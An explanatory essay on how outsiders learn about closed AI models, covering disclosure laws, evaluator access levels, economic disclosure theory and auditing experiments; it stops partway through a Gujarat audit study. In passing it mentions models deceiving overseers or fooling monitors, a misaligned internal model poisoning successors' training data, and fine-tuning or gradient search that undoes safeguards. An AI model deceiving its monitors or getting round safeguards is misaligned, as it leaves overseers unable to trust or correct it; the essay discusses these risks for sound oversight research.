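# Outside access to closed AI models: mandated disclosure, discretionary disclosure and privileged access for evaluators

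## Closed AI models and the three ways outsiders learn about them

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Outsiders use a closed model through an app or a programming interface (API) that the developer runs and can change or shut off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and alter them, and nobody can recall the copies. Most of the strongest models are closed, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series.

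Outsiders learn about closed AI models in three ways, each of which has a weakness. Mandated disclosure is information that a law requires a developer to publish or file. The law can specify the subject, but it rarely determines how much a reader will learn from the report. Discretionary disclosure is information a developer chooses to publish, so the developer decides its content, form and timing. Privileged access is access to a model, documents or staff that the public lacks. It goes to a government body or to a chosen evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Whoever grants this access decides how deep it goes and how long it lasts.

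Outsiders can study open-weight models and apply the conclusions to closed ones, but this only partly substitutes for access to the closed models, and it involves a delay. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. The lag may be shorter on hacking tasks. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on them as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But however small the lag, one company's open model is a poor guide to another company's training data, safeguards or internal practices.

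### What the developer knows

Besides the weights, a developer holds versions of a model that customers never use. These include checkpoints saved during training, "helpful-only" versions not trained to refuse harmful requests, and finished but unreleased models. Outsiders may not know which version they are using. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed six developers and found that most were too vague about model versions and the filters around them for researchers to reproduce each other's results.

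*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found them most opaque about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. Harrington and Vermeulen attribute the secrecy about training data to legal and reputational risk as well as competition.

Companies publish many test results, usually in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. But Wan and colleagues found that the methods behind the results often stay hidden, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests. This overlap matters because a model can score well on questions whose answers were in its training data. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information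 rarely lets a reader establish whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. If a system card doesn't mention a test, for example, outsiders can't tell whether the developer never ran it or left out a failure.

Developers also use their own models internally to write code, generate training data, evaluate other models and do AI research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) list facts that would help outsiders judge the risk, including how long the models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the models can fool their monitors. They worry that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could poison the training data of its successors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also identifies internally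 deployed systems as the ones the public and policymakers know least about. This gap in knowledge could grow if companies keep more of their models internal. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release, though this is a small sample of people in the field.

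The last item is incidents, such as a theft of weights or a model deceiving the staff who oversee it. The developer usually finds out first, and may be the only one who ever finds out if the incident has no effect outside the company.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A precise description of a safeguard helps people who want to get around it, and training methods are trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details should stay confidential and that interpreting the rest often takes expertise. They therefore favor showing the details to independent auditors under controlled conditions instead of relying on publication alone.

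### The bodies on the outside

The developers most involved in outside-access arrangements in 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. METR is a nonprofit evaluator that measures what AI systems can do on their own and reviews companies' claims about risk. Apollo Research is an evaluator best known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it works with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and tests models before release. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU AI Office, part of the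 European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's requirements for developers of general-purpose models.

Only the AI Office has enforcement powers over developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that UK AISI lacks direct regulatory powers and that neither the companies nor the rest of the US government is legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

### Who decides, who sees, who can check

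California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is a good example of mandated disclosure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish "summaries" of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The disclosure provisions set no minimum level of detail, so the developer decides what goes into each summary, and a passage in a system card is enough to comply. The developer may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns permit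 and keeps the full text for five years.

Anyone can read the published summaries, but summaries of the risks from internal use go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must send these every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Reports of critical safety incidents, due within 15 days of discovery, also go only to that office. California's public records law doesn't cover these reports or the internal-use summaries. The public will get anonymised, aggregated figures on incidents once a year, starting in January 2027. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This discourages developers from lying, but it doesn't let readers compare a published summary with the assessment behind it.

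European rules require more on paper. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice. Under the Code, they submit a detailed safety report before release, including external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Yet Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues find that the Californian law and the European Code both mention internal use without specifying what information developers must give about it.

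One example of discretionary disclosure is a figure that Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues take from Anthropic's publications. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from using the company's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic chose to release this figure publicly, and it is informative because it bears on how fast AI might speed up AI research. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and Anthropic could have withheld the figure if it had been embarrassing.

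A single document often contains both mandated and discretionary disclosures. For example, a Californian developer can put its mandatory summaries in the system card alongside material it chose to add, and a reader who doesn't know the statute can't easily tell them apart.

With privileged access, a company lets an outside evaluator examine its models, and the public learns what the evaluator reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Participation was voluntary. Readers can't examine the models themselves, so they have to trust METR's report, which came with a statement that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

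When the evaluator is a government, the public may get less than that. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, and developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A month later, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments, though the testing continued.

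Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant privileged access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment. The Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that the companies can also limit what evaluators see or do without them. This is true even of embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for a period. Several companies began to admit embedded evaluators in 2026.

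### Four kinds of access to a model

How much an evaluator can learn about a closed model depends heavily on the access its developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. Suppose an evaluator must judge whether a model could give expert help to someone making a biological weapon, and in ordinary use the model always refuses or gives useless answers. The model may lack the capability, or something may be holding it back, such as training to refuse, a separate filter, or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested).

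With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Testing the public product this way establishes little about what the model can do, because when it refuses a request, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have complied. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes richer forms of access that still count as black-box, including a helpful-only version of the model, disabled filters and visible raw reasoning. These often let the evaluator distinguish refusal from inability. A success proves that the capability exists, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator hasn't found the right prompt, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

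Grey-box access adds limited internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If a model produces a particular correct answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who draws 500 answers will miss it 61% of the time ($0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$). An evaluator who can read the probabilities can calculate the one-in-a-thousand figure directly by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but only for wordings they think to check. Such rare answers matter because a patient attacker can make a thousand attempts.

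White-box access gives evaluators everything inside the model: the weights, the activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) and the gradients (which show how small changes to an input or a weight would alter the output). It also lets them fine-tune the model, or train it further, which is the most direct tool for the weapons question. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a model gives expert answers only after training on a few examples that teach willingness but no biology, it already had the knowledge. If it still fails, the evaluator has better evidence that the capability is missing, though not proof. Gradients also allow an automated search for inputs that break the safeguards, including some that look like gibberish and that a person would never think to type.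 Activations may reveal whether the model represents the relevant concepts, but methods for reading them remain imperfect.

Outside-the-box access means access to the training data, code, internal test results, documents and staff behind a model. Our evaluator could learn whether the developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, and whether the developer's own testers had already elicited the capability. Such access can be very limited. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI only attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

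However, documents can't replace access to the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough, and that deeper access doesn't require handing over the weights. Evaluators can run white-box methods through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work on site.

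Researchers draw the boundaries between these kinds of access differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, who built one of several published scales of access, count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Because fine-tuning can reveal so much about a hidden capability, readers of an evaluation report learn little from the term "grey-box" unless the report also lists what the evaluators could do.

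Time limits what outside evaluators can do. Under the European Code, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so those looking for a hidden capability are mostly limited to existing tests.

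## Disclosure theory: when companies reveal, hide or obscure

A developer with a good test result has a reason to publish it, so outsiders may learn something when a developer publishes nothing. Economists have studied this inference since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers of ordinary goods and publicly traded companies. Their models are simple, but they lead to definite predictions about when a company voluntarily reveals what it knows and how it responds when the law requires disclosure.

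### The unravelling argument

Suppose five AI companies have each tested a model, and each model got a different whole-number safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Outsiders know this, but not which company got which grade. A company can publish its grade or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one, and it wants outsiders to rate it as highly as possible.

If five companies with grades from 1 to 5 all stay silent, outsiders can only assume that each has the average grade, 3. This underrates the grade-5 company by two points, so it publishes its grade. The four silent companies now average 2.5, so the grade-4 company publishes too. That lowers the average of the silent companies to 2, and the grade-3 company publishes. Outsiders now assume 1.5 for the last two, so the grade-2 company publishes. Only the grade-1 company is still silent, so outsiders can infer its grade. Economists call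 this process unravelling.

Full disclosure doesn't require competition between companies. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a single seller with a box that could hold 100 apples. If the seller truthfully writes "at least six" on the box, a careful buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Vague but true statements therefore don't help the seller. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data, facing a buyer who assumes that anything withheld is unfavorable. Grossman concluded that when disclosure costs nothing, no law is needed to require it. If AI companies fitted this model, outsiders would learn everything from discretionary disclosure that they could learn from mandated disclosure.

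The result depends on several assumptions:

- The company has the information, and outsiders know that it does.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Outsiders can check what the company publishes, so it can't gain by lying.
- Outsiders understand what they read, and they think the worst of silence.
- Everyone agrees on which results are good, and the company cares only about how outsiders rate it.
- A slightly better rating gets the company slightly better treatment.

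Milgrom noted that the first of these is demanding. In his model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can't verify such a statement from an AI developer, since they rarely know which tests it has run.

The last assumption often fails when the reader is a government. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that policymakers often choose among only a few options. Suppose a regulator can only allow or block a release, and allows any model whose expected grade is at least 3. If all five companies stay silent, the expected grade is 3, so the regulator allows all five models. The grade-5 company gains nothing by publishing, so unravelling never starts, and the regulator allows two models it would have blocked had it known their grades.

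### Two reasons to stay silent

Publishing may harm a company, for example if a detailed test result helps competitors or attackers. Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Smith sets out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, represents this harm as a fixed cost $c$ of disclosure. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A company then publishes only if its quality exceeds a threshold $T$, and outsiders rate silent companies at their average quality, $T/2$. A company at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so $T - c = T/2$, which gives $T = 2c$. The worst fifth of companies therefore stay silent if the cost is 0.1, and no company publishes if it is above 0.5.

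Outsiders still know that a silent company has a result and that it is below the threshold. Smith thinks cost is the more likely explanation when the company obviously has the information, for example when it redacts a contract that it must file with the US securities regulator. Redactions in an AI company's risk report are similar, because the reader can usually see that something is missing.

The other reason for silence is that outsiders may not know whether the company has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't hurt the business. In the version that Smith presents, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one of them.

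This case can be worked out exactly. Quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a company has tested its model with probability $p$. Untested companies have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 1/2. Tested companies publish if their quality is above a threshold $t$ and hide it otherwise, so those that hide have an average quality of $t/2$. The silent group therefore consists of a share $1-p$ of all companies that haven't tested and a share $pt$ that have tested and are hiding the result. A company exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so $t$ equals the average quality of the silent group:

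$$t=\frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2}+pt\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p)+pt}$$

Multiplying out gives

$$\frac{pt^2}{2}+(1-p)t-\frac{1-p}{2}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}.$$

| Chance that a company has tested ($p$) | Silence threshold ($t$) | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Because quality is evenly spread, the threshold is also the share of tested companies that hide their results. When half of companies have tested, a tested company with a quality of 0.3 stays silent and outsiders rate it at 0.41. When 90% have tested, outsiders would rate it at only 0.24 if it stayed silent, so it publishes.

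### What a duty to test would change

A duty to test would raise $p$ to 1, if outsiders trusted companies to comply. The silence threshold would then fall to zero and unravelling would work again, even without a duty to publish. But if outsiders have even a 1% doubt about whether a company has tested, 9% of tested companies can still hide their results. So a duty to test works much better if someone publicly confirms that each company has run the tests.

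The duty also has to specify the test. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) models a sender who privately chooses what to investigate and a receiver who sees neither the choice nor the result. An AI developer that must "assess catastrophic risk" by methods it chooses is in a similar position. It could run several tests of hacking ability and publish only the most reassuring result, and outsiders would have no reason to think that a particular unfavorable result existed.

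One remedy is to announce the tests in advance. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), an editor reserves a place for each study before seeing its results, so a suppressed result leaves a visible gap. An AI developer could similarly publish a list of its planned tests before training ends, then report a result or an explanation for each one. With such a list, the buyer in Milgrom's model would notice anything the salesman left out.

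Companies that choose their own tests may choose uninformative ones. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) found that when sellers decide what information to generate, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. In the paper's model, a planner can improve the information by raising the standard for passing. AI companies often report this kind of pass/fail result when they state whether a model has crossed a capability threshold that they defined themselves.

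Governments can also specify tests badly. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) mention in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that US bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but needn't test them with a heavier one or check how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A regulator who knows less than the company about where a product might fail will tend to leave such gaps, and they will probably be worse for a technology that changes every few months.

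### How companies can comply without informing anyone

A mandate requires a company to disclose, but the company still writes the report. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) models a manager who must disclose news to investors, only some of whom are sophisticated. The manager can write a simple report, which all investors understand but which leaves out some information. A complex report can include more information, but only sophisticated investors can use it. The manager can also obfuscate by adding irrelevant or needlessly technical detail, which makes the report complex without making it informative.

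In equilibrium, managers with very good news write complex, informative reports because they want the share price to respond as much as possible. Managers with middling news write simple reports, and those with very bad news write complex ones to obscure it. Complexity is therefore highest at the two extremes. Aghamolla and Smith found this U-shape in the quarterly reports of US companies from 1994 to 2019, measuring how good the news was by the stock market's reaction to each earnings announcement.

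Bertomeu (2023), in *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity*, objects that this model needs five carefully tuned parameters. He also objects that the equilibrium it always has implies that investors welcome complexity on average, which contradicts the evidence. His version has one parameter, the probability that readers understand an informative complex report. Company quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a simple report shows only that a company is above average. If readers understand informative complex reports three times in four, companies below 0.5 obfuscate, those between 0.5 and 0.67 write simple reports, and those above 0.67 write informative complex ones.

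In this example, readers rate a company at 0.33 if they can't understand its report. They know that about six in seven such reports are deliberately obscure, but the rest come from good companies whose honest reports were too hard to read. A company with a quality of 0.05 benefits because readers can't tell the two kinds apart. Unreadable reports therefore work like silence in Dye's model, except that they can also satisfy a duty to disclose.

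Not every long or technical system card is suspect. Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, found that low-quality products need not be complex, and that products become both more complex and better when the interests of their designers and users are better aligned. Perez and Prady, in *Complicating to Persuade?*, model an applicant seeking approval. The applicant simplifies the report if the reviewer would reject the application without further information. If the reviewer leans towards approval, the applicant may add complexity, which makes the reviewer less selective. This result favors putting the burden of proof on developers, at least where a regulator can block a release.

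Companies can also make a model look better by running more tests and highlighting the best results. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only $k$ of a seller's $N$ pieces of data, and found an equilibrium in which the seller shows the $k$ most favorable ones. Suppose test scores fall at random between 0 and 1. A company that runs ten tests and highlights the best five will show an average of about 0.73, while one that runs 20 and highlights the best five will show about 0.86, even if its model is no better. Readers who know how many tests were run can correct for this, but most readers of a system card don't know.

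A company might also bury a result in the material it publishes. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017) shows that a single firm under a disclosure mandate may deliberately overload consumers with information. Rules about format can help, but a firm can respond by making the product itself more complicated. Broad legal duties can cause overload without any bad intent. Grossman's example is the rule that companies issuing new stock must disclose every material fact. Issuers who fear lawsuits disclose so much, some of it irrelevant, that the disclosures no longer reveal quality.

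But Grossman also saw a use for broad disclosure duties. When a buyer doesn't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house, a law can require the seller to disclose the problems without being asked. Outsiders are often in this position with AI models, and a narrow list of required facts would miss problems that nobody outside the company had thought of. Grossman urged "extreme caution" about his case against disclosure laws, because the argument fails when disclosure is costly.

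A company also has discretion in applying definitions. If a law requires reports of "critical" incidents, the company makes the first judgment about which incidents qualify. Even a well-defined measure can distort how a company allocates its work. In their 1991 model of multitask work, Holmström and Milgrom show why rewarding a worker for one measurable task draws effort away from other tasks that compete for the same time. Suppose a safety team can either raise a published refusal score or improve the monitoring of internal models, which nobody outside can observe. Pressure to raise the score will shift staff away from monitoring, and overall safety could get worse while every published figure improves. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that rewards for measurable tasks should be weaker when important competing tasks are hard to measure.

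### The incentive not to look

A duty to publish results can also discourage a company from producing them. Suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the company hasn't yet tested. If it must publish any result, testing gives it an expected rating of 0.5, which is also what outsiders assume if it doesn't test and has nothing to publish. Testing gains it nothing on average, so it won't pay for a test.

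Now suppose the company may hide the result. Outsiders never rate a silent company above 0.5, since silent companies are either untested or hiding bad news. Even if silence earns 0.5, the company can test, publish anything above 0.5 and hide the rest. Half the time it publishes a result averaging 0.75, and the other half it gets 0.5, for an expected rating of 0.625. That is 0.125 more than it would get without testing, so it will run any test that costs less than 0.125 on this scale. The gain from testing grows if outsiders become more suspicious of silence.

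*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only when disclosure is mandatory. Under a mandate, outsiders can believe that a silent seller has not tested, because it would have to disclose any result. Without one, they suspect that it has tested and is hiding the result, and it can remove that suspicion only by testing and publishing.

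Polinsky and Shavell reach the more moderate conclusion that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In their model, companies learn less about product risks under a mandate, but they still have some reason to investigate because the results help them set prices. Which rule is better depends on whether the information lost through less testing outweighs the information gained from honest reporting. The rules become equivalent if companies must compensate customers for all harm, whatever precautions they took. But no AI company could pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, so liability makes the rules equivalent only for smaller harms.

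The literature is divided on whether mandatory disclosure discourages testing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. Buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent, or they won't look for socially useful information. Since AI developers are sellers, this model supports a mandate. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* later showed that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when owners know more than buyers even before investigating, as developers usually do.

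These papers mostly consider buyers and sellers. Many of the harms that worry AI researchers would fall on people who never used the product, so a developer has less reason to look for them than society would like, whether or not disclosure is mandatory. That strengthens the case for requiring tests as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would not discourage testing if the government could regulate perfectly how much companies investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this.

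Raising the penalties for withholding information may not lead companies to disclose more. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that sellers may disclose less often when damages rise or when they are more likely to get caught. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller said nothing, and the higher price tempts more sellers to say nothing. A fine paid to the state wouldn't raise the price this way, so the finding applies more to damages paid to customers than to public enforcement.

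### Do mandates work at all?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the broadest case against mandates in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that a mandate succeeds only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and readers notice it, understand it and use it, and that at least one of these steps nearly always fails. Lawmakers respond to each scandal by adding requirements, since disclosure looks cheap and offends few people. The documents become too long to read, and they compete for attention with the other disclosures people receive. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that mandates do harm when they replace regulation that would have protected people directly.

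Their examples are mostly patients, borrowers and consumers facing unfamiliar decisions. This part of the argument clearly applies to ordinary users of a chatbot, few of whom will read a catastrophic-risk assessment. It applies less well to researchers, insurers, large corporate customers and government agencies, who can employ people to read such documents.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already given a partial answer in *Full Disclosure* (2007), which asks why some disclosure policies work and others fail. They argue that a policy works when people get information in a form they can use, at the moment they are making a decision, and when their decisions then affect the discloser enough to change its behavior. For example, Los Angeles requires restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene at the entrance. Diners see the grade as they choose where to eat, so a restaurant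 with a poor grade loses customers and has a reason to clean its kitchen.

The two works conflict less than their titles suggest, because by both standards a mandate fails if nobody acts on what is disclosed. For AI, it therefore matters whether any reader of a filing can do something the developer cares about. For example, an agency could refuse a contract, or a corporate customer could choose another supplier. Neither can easily use the filing to make that choice if it contains nothing comparable across companies.

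### An evaluator who wants to be invited back

Privileged access could solve the central problem in Dye's model, because an evaluator who sees a developer's internal test records can confirm which tests exist and check whether the published results leave any out. But the public then has to rely on the report of an evaluator that may depend on the developer for future access. METR has acknowledged that it faces this incentive.

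Suppose an evaluator has found a serious problem and can report it bluntly or soften it, perhaps by leaving it out of the summary. Let $V$ be the value of future access to the evaluator. The chance of another invitation is $r_s$ after a soft report and $r_b$ after a blunt one. Someone exposes the softening with probability $d$, which costs the evaluator $L$ in lost reputation. Softening pays if

$$(r_s-r_b)V>dL.$$

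The following figures are invented, with $L$ set at 100 throughout.

| Arrangement | $r_s$ | $r_b$ | $V$ | $d$ | Gain from softening | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer selects, pays and controls publication | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.2 | 40 | 20 |
| Independent body selects | 0.7 | 0.7 | 100 | 0.2 | 0 | 20 |
| Independent funding only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.2 | 16 | 20 |
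| Publication rights only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 |

Softening is worthwhile only in the first arrangement. Independent selection removes the gain because the report no longer affects the next invitation. Independent funding lowers the value of being invited back, but not to zero, because an evaluator who takes no money from developers still needs their models for its work. If $L$ were 60 instead of 100, the expected loss under independent funding would be 12, and softening would be worthwhile there too.

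Publication rights make exposure more likely, because other experts can compare the evaluator's conclusions with its evidence. They also stop the developer from suppressing a blunt report. If a developer can veto publication, outsiders who see no report can't tell whether the evaluator found something bad or never had access, which is Dye's problem again. Announcing each evaluation when it begins would help reduce that uncertainty, even if the developer kept some power to redact.

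The inequality leaves out the developer's interest in being believed. A developer may prefer an evaluator known for blunt reports, because readers discount praise from a lenient one. In that case $r_b$ could exceed $r_s$, and the incentive to soften would disappear. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study a related case in which a sender commissions a study and can influence the report with some probability. They found that raising this probability can benefit the reader, because a sender whom readers distrust may have to commission a more informative study to persuade them. The benefit depends on readers knowing how much influence the sender has, which is a good reason to publish the terms of an evaluation contract.

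### Predictions

If Dye's model is right, developers should report most completely on tests that everyone knows they have run, such as a standard benchmark that all their rivals publish scores on. Missing results should be more common for tests that a developer designed itself. If outsiders also fail to assume the worst when a company stays silent, companies will withhold more than Dye's model predicts. Laboratory experiments can check this directly, because the experimenter knows what each sender knew.

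A new mandate will probably produce more filings, but readers are likely to learn least from them where the news is bad and the law leaves the wording to the company. *Complex Disclosure* (2021), a laboratory experiment, offers some support for the obfuscation models. The prediction is harder to test with real filings because it requires knowing the result behind the text, which outsiders usually learn only through a leak, an investigation or an evaluator with deep access. If the incentive not to look for problems is strong, companies will probably also run fewer formal tests of a risk once they have to publish the results, unless the law requires the tests too.

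If the disclosure model is right, evaluators whom a company selects and pays will report fewer problems than independently assigned evaluators with the same evidence. The gap should narrow when evaluators can publish without the company's consent. It would count against the model if a company with a real choice of evaluators kept inviting ones who write harsh reports.

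## Experiments on disclosure and auditing outside AI

Economists have tested several of these predictions on students, factories, hospitals and restaurants. None of these is much like an AI company, but in the best studies the researchers could compare each report with the truth, which outsiders can rarely do with an AI developer's reports.

### Silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) turned the unravelling argument into a two-player game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A computer shows one player, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The sender can reveal the number or stay silent, but can't lie. The other player, the receiver, then guesses it. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, while senders earn more when the guess is high. In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1, and receivers should treat silence as a 1.

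In practice, senders revealed the high numbers and withheld the low ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of withheld numbers, at least when they didn't learn the right answer after each round. Senders' predictions of receivers' guesses were accurate on average, and how much senders withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

Players moved much closer to full disclosure when they learned the true number after every round. Readers of AI companies' documents rarely find out what a developer knew but did not disclose, so they are more like the receivers who kept trusting silence too much.

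### Complicated reports

*Complex Disclosure*, by the same three economists, comes closest to directly testing obfuscation under a mandate. The sender has to report the secret number, now between 1 and 10, truthfully but chooses how complicated to make the report. The sender picks a length from 1 to 20, and the computer generates that many whole numbers that add up to the secret number. A 2 can appear as "2" or as 20 positive and negative numbers that sum to 2. The receiver has 60 seconds to guess the secret number.

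In the main sessions, 294 people aged 25 or under played 30 rounds each, switching between sender and receiver and learning the secret number after every round. Senders chose short reports, of five numbers or fewer, less than half the time. If receivers had always assumed the worst about long reports, every sender with a number above 1 would have had a reason to avoid them. Over 72% of senders chose a report of at least 15 numbers when the secret number was 1 or 2, and over 72% chose a short one when it was 9 or 10.

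Senders gained by hiding bad numbers this way. Receivers guessed 1.2 too high on average when the secret number was 1, and only 0.4 too low when it was 10. Guesses at either end of the scale can err in only one direction, so that limit alone doesn't explain why the errors were much larger at the bottom. Measured from the lowest possible payoff, senders with a 2 could expect to earn 71% more than they would have if receivers had seen through every report.

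The receivers knew that senders used long reports to hide low values. Asked afterwards, they estimated that the value hidden in reports of 16 to 20 numbers averaged 2.5. The true average was 3.6, and their guesses during the game had averaged 4.2. They were therefore too suspicious of long reports in general, but still guessed too high when judging a particular one.

The 2018 version of *Complex Disclosure* attributed receivers' mistakes to overconfidence. The experimenters gave 160 of the players a test with four sums of 20 numbers each. 34% got all four right, but 42% thought they had. A receiver who adds up a long report and gets 6 should suspect a mistake, because senders usually use long reports to hide low numbers, but an overconfident receiver trusts the sum. The version published in 2022 is more cautious and treats naivety about the senders as another possible explanation.

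Feedback helped receivers much less with long reports than with silence. Over 30 rounds, their overestimates of long reports shrank by only about half. This suggests that under a mandate without rules on format, readers can keep overestimating long reports even after repeated feedback. However, a mandate still puts the information in the document, and anyone with a calculator and a few more minutes could have solved these reports perfectly. The players also met anonymous, changing partners, so senders couldn't gain or lose a reputation for clarity, whereas AI developers publish for many of the same readers every time.

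### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested something very close to the prediction about evaluators whom a company selects and pays. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator.

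The rules barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

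- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
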